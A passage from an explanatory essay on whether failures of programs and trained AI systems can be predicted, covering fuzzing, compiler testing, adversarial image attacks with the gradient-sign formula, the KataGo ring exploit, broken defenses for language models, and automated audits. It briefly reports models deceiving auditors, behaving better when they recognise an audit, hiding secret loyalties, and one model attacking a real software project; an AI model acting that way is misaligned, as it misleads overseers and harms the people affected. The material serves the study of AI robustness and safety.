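2. Start a collection with a few valid inputs, such as small image files.
3. Pick an input from the collection and change it at random, for example by flipping a bit or deleting some bytes.
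4. Run the program on the changed input.
5. If the program crashes or hangs, save the input for the developers.
6. If the input reached a branch that no earlier input had reached, add it to the collection. Otherwise, discard it.
7. Go back to step 3.

Step 6 can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed. Suppose a program reads four-byte files and crashes only on the file "BOOM", which it checks one letter at a time. Each byte has 256 possible values, so random files would take 256^4, or about 4.3 billion, attempts on average. A fuzzer that changes one byte at a time, always starting from its latest discovery, has a 1 in 1,024 chance per attempt of picking the right position and the right letter. Each correct letter opens a new branch, so the fuzzer keeps that file and builds on it. Finding all four letters this way takes about 4,096 attempts on average. If the program compared all four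 letters at once, a partly correct file would not open a new branch, so the fuzzer would not keep it.

Someone also has to write a fuzz target, a short program that passes the generated inputs to the code under test. The target limits what the fuzzer can find. The Hacker News (2024) reported that Google had used language models to write new targets and found a flaw in OpenSSL, the encryption library, that had probably been there for two decades. Google said the existing human-written targets could not have exposed it. FuzzingBrain's *What Changed Since the Last Campaign* lists another OpenSSL flaw that went unnoticed for 25 years until researchers repaired a broken target.

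Google's free OSS-Fuzz service continuously runs fuzzers on open-source software. By May 2025, it had helped developers find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs in 1,000 projects. All of these defects were in code that anyone could read. The totals don't show how many defects remain, or how many of those found would have affected users.

### Searching for bugs in compilers

A fuzzer can easily recognize a crash, but a wrong answer is harder to recognize because the tester needs to know the right one. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) avoided this problem by comparing compilers with each other. They used a tool called Csmith to generate random C programs, compiled each program with several compilers, and ran the results. If one compiler's output differed from the rest, that compiler was probably wrong.

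This works only if each program has a single correct meaning. The C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behavior, such as letting certain numbers overflow, and a compiler may do anything in those cases. Most of Csmith's complexity comes from avoiding undefined behavior.

In three years, the team reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on at least one valid program and mistranslated another without warning. One version of GCC, a widely used compiler, mistranslated a test of whether 1 is greater than 255, and the compiled program gave the result as true.

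CompCert, the compiler that comes with a proof, did much better. Csmith found six bugs that made it produce wrong code, all in the unproved code that translated the source before the proved stages. In two other cases, CompCert produced a number too large for a 16-bit field because its description of the processor left out the field's limit, but the next tool in the chain caught the error. CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to cover more of the early stages. Yang and colleagues tested the new version for about six years of processor time and found no wrong code. CompCert's mistakes came from unproved code and an incomplete specification, and Fonseca and colleagues later found similar causes in other verified systems.

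Csmith also shows a limit of guiding a search by coverage, since a line that has run correctly thousands of times can still fail on a new combination of values. Adding 10,000 of Csmith's programs to GCC's own tests raised the share of GCC's lines that ran from 75.13% to only 75.58%, yet Csmith found bugs that those tests had missed.

A search can also run out of failures it can find. John Regehr, one of Csmith's creators, agreed in a discussion on his blog that compilers had had years to develop an immunity to the tool before another team's method began finding more bugs. He said that people find more bugs when they use more techniques.

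### The flood of 2026

A language model can combine prediction with search by reading code, identifying a possible flaw, writing an input to trigger it and running the program to check. This helped make 2026 a record year for vulnerabilities.

Developers and researchers register known vulnerabilities in a public list, where each gets a CVE number. CyberScoop reported more than 40,000 new entries in 2025. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) found that evidence of attacks first appeared for 495 vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of those published in the same period. That implies about 35,000 new entries in six months. The technology site Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) that the year's total had passed 100,000 by mid-November.

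Attacks did not grow nearly as fast. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports that about 200 vulnerabilities came under attack within a month of publication in the first half of 2026, compared with 196 in 2024 and 194 in 2025. It also reports that attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%, of 1,061 vulnerabilities that people had found with AI. The others were not necessarily harmless, because developers may have fixed some in time and VulnCheck can count only attacks that somebody noticed.

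Repairs have fallen behind discoveries. In *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), Infosecurity Magazine reported on Project Glasswing, in which selected organizations use Anthropic's models to look for flaws. Anthropic's public ledger had 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that maintainers had been told about. Anthropic reported more than 23,000 findings from the project, and VulnCheck could match only 126 of them to published CVEs, but this gap is a poor measure of unfinished repairs because some findings may be duplicates or too minor to list. Kilian and Ingram (2026), in *From Finding to Fixing*, acknowledge that Google's own searches add to the burden on the people who maintain open-source software.

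The surge is evidence both for and against the idea that failures can be predicted from code. Nobody had pointed out thousands of defects in readable programs, some of them decades old. But language models found many of these defects partly by reading the code, so it did contain the information a forecaster would have needed.

### A small push to every pixel

Random inputs crashed a quarter of Unix programs, but random noise hardly affects a good image classifier. To make a classifier fail with a small change, an attacker has to calculate that change. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed how simple the calculation can be.

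Take a linear classifier that distinguishes pictures of 7s from pictures of 3s. It multiplies the brightness of each pixel, x₁ to xₙ, by a weight and adds up the results:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b.

A positive score s means "7", and the classifier's probability for "7" is 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). An attacker wants to lower the score without changing any pixel by more than a small amount ε. She should darken every pixel that has a positive weight and brighten every pixel that has a negative one, each by the full ε. Every pixel then lowers the score by ε times the size of its weight. If the weights have an average size of m, the total drop is

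ε · m · n.

In an invented example, a picture has 10,000 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, the average size of the weights is 0.05, and the attacker can change each pixel by 0.01. The attack lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.05 × 10,000 = 5. If the picture scored 3 before, which means a 95% probability of being a 7, it now scores −2, which means a probability of 12%. The change to the picture would be too small to notice. In a picture of 100 pixels, the same attack would lower the score by only 0.05.

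If the attacker instead tossed a coin to decide whether to raise or lower each pixel, most of the changes would cancel out. The score would typically move by about ε · m · √n, which is 0.05 in the large picture, a hundredth of the shift the calculated attack produces. A tester who relied on random noise would almost never find this failure.

For a neural network, the attacker replaces the weights with slopes. She calculates how the loss J would change if each pixel became slightly brighter, and changes the picture by

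η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ),

where sign(∇ₓJ) is +1 for each pixel where the slope is positive and −1 where it is negative. Training adjusts the weights to make the loss smaller, and the attack adjusts the picture to make it larger. The objective therefore guides this search directly, but the attacker also needs the trained network, or one like it, to calculate the slopes.

Goodfellow and colleagues tried the attack on a linear classifier that distinguished 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate on ordinary pictures. At ε = 0.25, which changed the pictures visibly but left the digits readable, the error rate rose to 99%.

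This kind of failure is now one of the easiest to predict before training. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, pushes nearly all image classifiers below 10% accuracy unless their developers trained them to resist such attacks. An engineer who predicts that an ordinary classifier will fail this way will almost always be right, but she can't say which pixels to change until the network has been trained.

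### What became of the defenses

In 2014 a repair seemed close. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on attacked pictures as well as ordinary ones, creating new attacks as it learned. Its error rate on attacked pictures fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. They thought the cause of the errors was that networks respond to their inputs too linearly, so that many tiny changes add up as they do in the formula. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) called this explanation "generally accepted".

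Both conclusions now look too optimistic. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks were less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions, which contradicts an assumption behind the explanation. The defense can also fail against other attacks. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) trained a network on gradient-sign attacks that changed each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range. The network correctly classified 84.89% of ordinary photographs but 0.00% of those altered by AutoAttack. With changes of up to 2/255, a network trained the same way correctly classified 74.72% of the altered photographs.

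Researchers have repeatedly proposed defenses that others then broke. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes reviews in which attackers got past all ten methods tested for detecting altered images, seven of nine defenses from a leading 2018 conference, and all thirteen of a later group. Some defenses come with a mathematical guarantee, similar to a proof about a program, that no change smaller than a certain size will alter the answer. That size is typically too small for a person to see.

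Training against stronger attacks helps more. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the best accuracy under attack in 2024 was 71%. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) estimated that existing methods would level off near 90% even with unlimited computing power. Some of the remaining errors may not be real mistakes, because people also stopped giving the original label to about 10% of the altered photographs.

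Language models have safeguards against users seeking harmful help and against instructions hidden in what they read. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) noted that attackers had broken more than 50 published defenses for earlier kinds of model, but suggested that testing language models might cost too much for outsiders to do the same. Later that year, in *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini, Sitawarin and their colleagues (2025) tested 12 defenses for language models and found that none held up against attackers who adapted to it.

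### How to beat a Go program by playing badly

A system trained to win a competitive game might have fewer weaknesses than an image classifier, which is built to handle photographs rather than opponents. KataGo is one such game-playing system. It learned Go by playing against itself, and it is far stronger than any human. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and can capture a group of stones by surrounding it.

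Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program, the adversary, for the sole purpose of beating it:

- The adversary started from random weights and played against a frozen copy of KataGo.
- It learned only from its own moves, because the researchers wanted it to exploit KataGo and not to imitate it.
- When it looked ahead, it asked KataGo's network what KataGo would play next. It could not see the network's weights.
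- It began with early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones when it was winning often enough. Later, the researchers also let KataGo look further ahead.

The first adversary, trained with 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo, won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without look-ahead. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer Go rules in use. The researchers then added a rule to KataGo's code that forbade passing while a pass could still change the result, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

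So the researchers trained another adversary, using about 14% as much compute as KataGo's training took. This adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before. The adversary won 97.3% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits (steps of look-ahead) per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. When KataGo used ten million visits per move, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. But the adversary plays Go so badly that human amateurs beat it.

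One of the researchers, an expert player, studied the adversary's games and learned to use its strategy without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, and also won after giving it a nine-stone head start. People can copy the strategy because it consists of building a recognizable shape, which a player can aim for whatever the opponent does. An altered photograph, by contrast, depends on thousands of small changes that nobody could make by hand.

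The researchers expected KataGo to have weak spots, because no program can play a game as complex as Go perfectly. But its objective, winning games, gave them no reason to suspect rings of stones. Many enthusiasts and professionals had played against KataGo since 2019, but as far as the researchers know, none had exploited either weakness.

### Three attempts to repair it

KataGo's developer began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022. The change soon made KataGo almost immune to the original adversary, but after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of games against the improved version at 4,096 visits.

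Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo and two other defenses. One trained KataGo and an adversary to beat each other over nine rounds. The other replaced the usual type of network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently.

| Defense | New attack | Visits per move by the defender | Attacker's win rate |
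|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, to December 2023 | Tricking KataGo into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions, to May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Ring, by the ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Ring, by a newly trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

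The defenses did make attacks harder. The newly trained adversary in the fourth row won only 4% of games when the defender made 4,096 visits per move, but its training had used less than 5% as much computing power as the defender's. The team needed few resources to protect KataGo against any one fixed attack, but protecting it against the next attack was much harder, even when that attack was another ring.

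### Searching for bad behavior in conversation

Most of the ways a language model could fail have no simple score, so developers have begun to use other models to look for them. Anthropic released one such tool, Petri, in October 2025. A later version, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, works roughly as follows. A researcher describes a situation to explore, such as an employee discovering fraud. An auditor model then talks to the model under test, playing the other people and inventing the results of any tools the model uses. The auditor can also go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. Finally, a judge model scores the conversation against a fixed list of criteria.

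In its first trial, on 14 leading models, Petri found behavior including deception and whistleblowing, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits*. The tool now comes with more than 170 starting situations, which have the same role as fuzz targets, since the auditor is unlikely to find a failure that none of them leads toward.

A language model may recognize an audit and behave better during it, whereas a program can't detect fuzzing. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) therefore added measures to make its audit conversations more realistic. Auditors also have trouble knowing what they have missed. To address this, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built 56 models for *AuditBench* (2026) with hidden habits, such as a secret loyalty, that the models don't admit to when asked. Because the researchers know the habits, they can count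 how many an auditor misses. In practice nobody has a list of a model's hidden habits, and Anthropic's tests before release did not lead it to expect Mythos 5's attack on a real software project.

### Can anyone trace the failure to a cause?

In software, the cause of a failure can usually be found with enough work. Yang and colleagues traced one failure to a shortcut in LLVM, a widely used compiler. LLVM may simplify "x equals a, or x is less than b" to "x is less than b" if a is less than b. In the failing program, a was 0 and b was −3, so the shortcut did not apply. But LLVM compared the two numbers as if neither could be negative, which turned −3 into a huge positive number, so it made the simplification anyway. Knowing about this faulty comparison, programmers can predict which other programs will fail.

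Turning a failing program into a useful bug report can be slow. Csmith found the most bugs with programs averaging 81 kilobytes, and the team often had to shorten a failing program by hand before a developer could use it. They could automatically count wrong results, but not the separate bugs that caused them.

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause of KataGo's errors on ring positions by comparing two positions that differed by a single stone, which completed a ring in one and broke it in the other. A few groups of values in the network's 26th layer differed greatly between the two positions, and training on ring positions changed the same groups. These results locate part of the problem, but they don't explain what the network calculates there or predict which rings KataGo will misjudge.

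KataGo's developer had a theory that the usual type of network judges whether a group is safe by a local method that fails on large groups. Tseng and colleagues built the vision transformer partly to test this theory, and it also lost to the ring attack. They now suspect the cause is training by self-play, in which a program never faces an opponent that plays differently from itself. They had to train a new system to test a theory about why a trained system failed, whereas a programmer can often change a line of code and run the test again.

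### Does a repair remove the whole class?

If a programmer makes tsort check the length of each name, no long name can overflow that list again, including names nobody has tested. The same mistake may still exist in other programs. Removing the whole class of mistakes takes something broader, such as a language that checks every list automatically or a proof like CompCert's.

Retraining KataGo on rings helped it handle the rings it had practiced, but adversaries then found new ones. To a human player, the new rings are minor variations that need no new defense. The early-passing trick is the only KataGo weakness that researchers have removed completely, and they did it with a rule written in ordinary code. They could state exactly which passes were dangerous, but nobody has written an equally simple rule for dangerous rings.

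It is even harder to tell whether a repair to a language model has worked. Anthropic has had Claude train other models to do better on public tests for failures such as deception and sycophancy. A better score could mean that a model has stopped failing in these ways altogether, or only in situations resembling the test.

### Do separately made systems share the failure?

Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output from a Csmith program. On his blog, in *Who Fuzzes the Fuzzer?*, Regehr answered "almost never" when asked whether the same bug turned up in several compilers. Knight and Leveson, by contrast, found shared errors among their students' programs. Yang and colleagues suggest that most compiler bugs arise in stages that work on an internal form of the program, which differs widely between compilers. Programs that share code do share bugs. Miller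 and colleagues crashed the spelling checker on all six systems, most of which had common ancestors.

Trained systems share failures much more readily. Goodfellow and colleagues averaged the answers of twelve networks, each trained from a different random start, to see whether their individual errors would cancel out. Pictures altered to fool only one of the twelve gave the group an error rate of 87.9%. The twelve had trained on the same data, but the researchers point out that altered pictures often fool networks trained on separate data too. They think this happens because networks trained for the same task learn similar functions.

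The KataGo adversary beat two other superhuman programs it had never played before, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, in 6.1% and 3.5% of games, even though it loses to amateurs. Humans using the ring strategy did better, and also beat FineArt, a program whose code is not public. An engineer who learns how one trained system fails can therefore make a useful forecast about others trained for the same task, even if she can't inspect them. She has much less reason to expect a bug in one compiler to appear in another.

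## Would a hand-built AI be easier to predict than a trained one?

Compilers and Go programs do different jobs, so comparing their failures can't show whether a hand-built AI would be easier to predict than a trained one. For a fair test, somebody would have to hand-write an AI as capable as a trained one. In the 2010s, AI safety researchers argued about whether to try to build powerful AI in roughly this way.

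Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) were on one side of the debate, and Paul Christiano was on the other. The researcher Jessica Taylor, who set out both positions in 2017, described a choice between "principled" AI, based on theories similar to probability theory, and "messy" AI, found by gradient descent or brute-force search. MIRI wanted designers to understand how an AI forms beliefs and chooses actions, but the AI could still learn facts for itself rather than have them all typed in.

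### Which reasoning do the designers understand?

Taylor called a system's reasoning "top-level" if its designers understand how it works. The top level may produce "subsystem" reasoning, whose algorithm the designers don't understand. AlphaGo's top level includes its search through possible moves and the procedure that trained its network. Its subsystem reasoning is whatever the network does when it proposes a move. An engineer can learn from the search code how AlphaGo uses the network's proposed moves, but not why the network proposed them.

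Taylor reconstructed MIRI's main worry as an argument:

1. The first AI systems powerful enough to change the course of history will be good at planning.
2. If AI development continues as usual, designers will not write that planning into the top level.
3. The planning will therefore arise in subsystems.
4. Planning that arises there will probably serve goals that nobody chose, with catastrophic results.

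Soares wanted the planning to happen in "transparent boxes rather than black boxes". Minimax, a classic method for playing games, is one example. The program picks the move that leads to the best outcome for it if its opponent plays as well as possible. A person could reason the same way, so a designer can explain why the program chose a move even if she couldn't have done all the calculations.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who discussed the argument with Taylor, was most skeptical of step 1. He expected the first such systems to plan only in particular domains, as AlphaGo does in Go. That objection is weaker now that a single language model can plan both a software project and an attack on a computer network. Steps 2 and 3 describe today's language models well, since nobody wrote their planning by hand. Step 4 depends on what training teaches a system beyond its objective, which is hard to predict.

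Christiano preferred to make trained systems safe. Taylor gave several reasons for this view, including that good reasoning might be as messy and hard to formalize as biology. AI safety researchers were also a small minority in the field, so they were unlikely to invent a design as capable as everybody else's. People might not use a safe AI that was much less capable than an unsafe one.

In a 2016 exchange on the website Arbital, a correspondent, apparently Christiano, wrote that hand-coding had a poor record compared with learning, and that it was an empirical question which parts of the problem an AI could learn. Yudkowsky (2016) worried that nobody could settle that question in time. If simple learning systems misbehaved, his opponents could say that more capable ones wouldn't, and if the simple ones behaved well, he could say that the test problems were too similar to the training problems.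 He also thought that using a system whose workings people don't understand even in the abstract could be fatal, though he didn't object to trying both approaches in parallel.

### "We train for X and get X"

When the two men returned to the subject in 2018, Yudkowsky complained that Christiano often reasoned as if "We train for X and get X". He expected a trained system to do mostly what its loss rewarded but to have "weird squiggles", meaning inputs that look ordinary but make it do something nobody intended. His main example was the altered pictures that fool image classifiers. He didn't think more computing power would remove the squiggles. He also expected a powerful system to run into them more often than chance would suggest, because searching hard for ways to reach a goal leads to unusual situations.

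Christiano replied that developers can keep retraining a system on whatever new situations it meets. He thought neural networks behaved as if they satisfied a regret bound, a limit on how many more mistakes a learner makes than the best model it could have learned. Suppose, with invented figures, that the limit after T decisions is 10√T. The average number of extra mistakes per decision is then at most

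10√T / T = 10 / √T.

The bound is 10% after 10,000 decisions and 1% after a million. An engineer can use it to predict that the failure rate will fall, but not which decisions will go wrong. Christiano acknowledged that a system could do arbitrarily badly after deployment until its developers retrained it, and that a catastrophic mistake might leave them no chance to do so. He hoped to prevent this by having AI systems search, while the model was still in the lab, for inputs that cause such mistakes. He also argued that the model would only have to keep well away from catastrophic actions, which might be much easier to learn than matching people's wishes exactly.

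He also predicted that training a classifier on altered pictures would probably make it robust to them, given a large enough network and enough data. He asked whether Yudkowsky would predict the opposite.

The later evidence is mixed. Researchers have estimated that image classifiers level off near 90% accuracy under attack, which is about as well as people do. If that's right, Christiano was roughly correct about images. The Go program KataGo fits Yudkowsky's view better, because it was still vulnerable to new adversaries after retraining. But Christiano's prediction was about networks with enough capacity and data, and nobody knows how much would be enough for Go.

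### Dewey's doubts

Daniel Dewey led work on technical AI safety at Open Philanthropy, a funder that had given MIRI a grant. In 2017 he and his colleagues reported spending more than 100 hours trying to write down the case for MIRI's research on principled AI. He estimated about a 20% chance that this research would significantly help people build safe AI if it matured while little other safety work was done. He lowered his estimate to about 10% after allowing for other safety research.

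One of Dewey's reasons was that he had looked for cases in which a complete mathematical description of an AI system had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in a real one, and had found none. He thought it more promising to train AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. A very harmful decision would then have to follow from a series of steps that people endorsed.

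Soares answered with an example from the C language, whose designers chose in the early 1970s to mark the end of a piece of text with a zero instead of storing its length at the beginning. He called this a small decision that was still a major source of security flaws decades later. A programmer who understood the convention could have predicted a class of failures in programs that nobody had written yet. Soares added that serious flaws in an advanced AI's design would most likely just stop it from working, and that its code would not have to be free of bugs.

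Dewey's doubt that MIRI's theories would apply to early advanced AI has held up so far, since the leading systems of 2026 are trained networks. Companies built these systems because they worked, so their success doesn't show that they are easier to predict than hand-built ones.

### Was the mess inevitable?

In 2025 Steve Byrnes reopened the argument by asking what Yudkowsky had meant in a 2022 tweet about mortal humans trying to align billions of inscrutable numbers. Byrnes asked whether a hand-built AI's source code would contain facts such as "tires are usually black". If it did, it would also have to cover muddy tires and countless other details, and would become too long for anyone to understand. If it didn't, it would have to define a learning algorithm. That algorithm might be short and clear, but so was the one that produced GPT-3. A smaller model wouldn't help much either, since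 an average adult knows about 20,000 words and a model with 175,000 weights would have fewer than nine weights per word.

One commenter replied that how people build something matters more than its size. Engineers secure a complex product by restricting how they build it, rather than building it arbitrarily and trying to secure it afterwards. It can be easy to prove that a carefully written program is safe, and hopeless to prove the same about an unknown file from the internet. The experiments with GPT-6 Astra support this on a small scale, since the Breakout network it wrote directly was much easier to read than trained ones.

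Another commenter suggested letting an AI's knowledge be as complicated as necessary while keeping its values simple enough to read. An engineer could then predict what the AI would aim for, but not how it would pursue that aim. But strange beliefs can lead an AI with harmless values to act strangely. If an AI wants paperclips and comes to believe that it lives in a simulation whose makers will give it real paperclips for some odd act, it will perform that act. Today's language models also use the same network for knowledge and decision-making, so there is no separate list of values to read.

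Someone also cited a theorem that Shane Legg proved in 2006, which suggests that a good predictor has to be complicated. For any program that predicts the next digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s, you can write a slightly longer program that runs it and outputs the opposite of each prediction. The first program will get every digit of that output wrong. A program that can learn to predict every sequence up to a certain complexity must therefore be roughly that complex itself.

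The theorem is weaker evidence that a capable AI must be messy than it seems. Its proof relies on a sequence designed to defeat the predictor, and the world does not usually produce such sequences. A short learning program can also get much of the complexity it needs from data, as current systems do, with fairly short training code and enormous sets of weights. So the theorem doesn't show that a capable AI's source code must be too long to read, nor does it help an engineer read what the AI has learned.

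If a team wrote out by hand everything a language model learns in training, the code would be too long for an engineer to read in a lifetime, whereas the training objective of a comparable model might fit on one page. To predict the hand-built system's failures, the engineer could still inspect and test its code one part at a time, and prove things about some of it. But this would work only if the parts didn't depend on each other in undocumented ways.

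Large programs often don't meet that condition. Soares, who favored building AI on understood principles, wrote in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023) that a codebase can seem to run smoothly until someone reads it and finds the decades-old hacks and coincidences that keep it working. He expected language models to be a similar mess inside. But people wrote the codebases he described, so a hand-built AI could have the same problem.

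Soares also proposed a test of whether researchers understand a trained system. They should be able to hand-write small programs that do parts of what it does and that nobody previously knew how to write, or predict its odd failures instead of finding them by trial and error. Astra's Breakout network would not pass, since programmers have known for decades how to write a program that plays Breakout.

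### Chess engines built both ways

Chess comes closer than most fields to a direct comparison. Engineers have built strong programs with hand-written and with learned evaluations, the part that judges who is winning. (Dennett had a hand-written program in mind when he wrote that designers could no longer predict the best chess computers from their design.)

In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon proposed an evaluation that a person can work out on paper. Apart from a term for the king, it was

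score = 9Q + 5R + 3(B + N) + P − 0.5W + 0.1M.

Each letter stands for White's count minus Black's: Q, R, B, N and P for queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns, W for pawn weaknesses, and M for legal moves. Stockfish, a leading open-source engine, used a much more elaborate formula of this kind until 2020. Its programmers chose what to measure, but they set many of the numbers in the formula by having versions of the program play each other, so even this evaluation came partly from an automatic search.

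A reader can find a failure in Shannon's formula without playing a game. Nothing in it measures whether the side with more pieces can do anything with them. In a puzzle that the physicist Roger Penrose publicized in 2017, Black has a queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns, and White has four pawns besides the king. Black's advantage is

9 + 2 × 5 + 3 × 3 + (5 − 4) = 29 points,

which is more than three queens. But Black's queen and rooks are stuck behind pawns, and all three bishops move on dark squares. White can draw by leaving the blocked pieces alone and moving the king around on light squares. Chess programs of the time judged that Black was winning easily. An engineer could have predicted this kind of failure from the formula and constructed a position to trigger it, though not how often such positions would come up in real games.

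Leela Chess Zero, which began in 2018, learned its evaluation by playing against itself. Its training rewarded the result of the game, so a win in 20 moves scored the same as a win in 100. Someone who knew only this objective could have predicted that Leela would take more moves than necessary in winning positions, and early versions did. The developers later trained it to estimate how many moves remained, so it could choose quicker wins.

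Leela could also overlook a surprising sacrifice, and explaining that failure takes both the code and the network. The network gives each legal move a probability P of being worth exploring. Leela's hand-written search then explores the move with the highest value of

average result so far + c · P · √N / (1 + n),

where N is the number of positions it has explored from here, n is how many of those followed this move, and c is a constant. Suppose, for illustration, that c is 2, that Leela's favorite move has an average result of 0.3, and that a brilliant sacrifice starts at 0 with a P of only 0.001. Leela will not try the sacrifice until 2 × 0.001 × √N is greater than about 0.3, so it has to explore about 22,500 positions first. With less time, it will miss the winning move altogether.

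An engineer can learn from the search code that this kind of failure is possible, and can calculate how much search time would prevent it. To find a position that triggers it, she has to run the network and look for good moves to which it assigns a low probability. In Taylor's terms, she can foresee the kind of failure from the top level, but what triggers it depends on the subsystem.

Hand-written search causes its own errors. If a program looks a fixed number of moves ahead and is about to lose a bishop, it may give up a pawn just to delay the loss beyond the last move it searches, and then lose both pieces. Hans Berliner, a chess champion and computer scientist, called this the horizon effect in the 1970s. It can be predicted just from knowing that the search stops at a certain depth.

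In 2020 Stockfish's developers added a neural network of about ten million weights to judge positions, and kept the hand-written search. They reported that the new version typically won at least ten times as many pairs of games against its predecessor as it lost. The first networks learned from scores that the old Stockfish had calculated, and later ones also learned from Leela's games. Version 16.1, released in 2024, no longer contained the hand-written formula for judging positions.

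The developers replaced an evaluation they could read with one that played better. Few chess players would object, since the new engine makes fewer mistakes of every kind that matters to them. Judging only from the four errors above, an engineer could predict kinds of failure about equally well in either type of engine. The hand-written formula would make it easier for her to construct a failing position without running the program.

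### What happened to XCON

Chess has fixed rules and a small board, but XCON's hand-written rules had to work in a business that kept changing. XCON configured computers for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), choosing parts to meet each customer's requirements and working out how they fitted together. A typical computer had about 90 components, including cabinets and cables.

According to *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a university lecture page, DEC had tried to write a conventional program for the task and failed. John McDermott then wrote XCON as a collection of rules, each specifying what to do under certain conditions. Suppose one rule is "if a disk drive has no space, add a cabinet", and another is "if a cabinet has no power, add a cable". Adding the cabinet triggers the second rule, so XCON adds a cable next. An engineer can understand both rules at a glance, but to predict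 what XCON will do with an order, she has to work out which rules will trigger which others.

According to the lecture page, by 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy and was saving DEC an estimated $25 million a year. If that accuracy applied to all the orders, XCON got between 1,600 and 4,000 of them wrong.

*Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, 1987) reports that after seven years XCON had grown to 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year. It still performed satisfactorily but was becoming harder to change, so DEC developed a new rule language, RIME, and wrote a successor to XCON in it.

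A system with 6,200 rules has about 19 million pairs of rules, and each pair might interact. If half the rules change in a year of 250 working days, programmers change about 12 a day. Someone who had learned the whole system would have to relearn half of it within a year.

XCON therefore supports the view that readable parts don't guarantee a predictable whole, but the evidence is indirect. The programmers had trouble changing the system, and neither source records whether they could predict its mistakes. When XCON got an order wrong, a programmer could list the rules it had applied and look for the bad one, which was an advantage over a neural network.

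### Can people turn a trained network back into a program?

If researchers could translate a trained network into readable source code, developers could have both the ability that comes from training and the advantages of a program. Mechanistic interpretability began with something like this aim. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes a founding paper that compares the work to recovering source code from a compiled program and expresses the hope that it might even help people anticipate problems in models not yet built.

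A translation of a model's internal activity is complete if it can replace the original without making the model perform worse. Sparse autoencoders, the leading method of 2024, fell far short of that standard. They are extra networks that re-express a model's internal activity as a list of features, most of them zero at any moment, that researchers hope people can name. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that when researchers replace the activity in one layer of a language model with the sparse autoencoder's version, the model usually predicts text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Replacing several layers could make it worse still.

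Cammarata thinks this detour through extra networks was mostly unnecessary. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. He preliminarily estimates that in Qwen3-32B, a newer language model, about 90% of the units he counted have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. He does not yet understand 2–4%. He warns that these figures depend on how weak a response one counts and what one regards as a single job.

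*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, reports that researchers can describe neurons concisely and predict when they will respond. According to testingthewaters, it also reports that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activity in one type of model increased the loss by 2.9%. Bushnaq's argument applies here too. A small percentage increase can represent a large loss of ability, because language models need a great deal of extra training to lower an already low loss slightly.

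Researchers can also find meaning where there is none. In 2009 a team put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found brain activity that seemed related to the task. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) points out that several popular methods, including sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations of neural networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. A convincing description of a neuron is therefore weak evidence by itself. The evidence is stronger if the description correctly predicts when the neuron will respond to new text, and if the same method finds nothing in a random network.

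In December 2026, Lindsey reported that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, but that translating its internal activity into text was proving tractable. One such tool is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built from two copies of the language model under study:

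1. The researchers record a list of numbers from inside the model as it reads or writes.
2. The first copy turns the numbers into a short text.
3. The second copy sees only the text and tries to recover the numbers.
4. Training rewards both copies when the recovered numbers are close to the originals.

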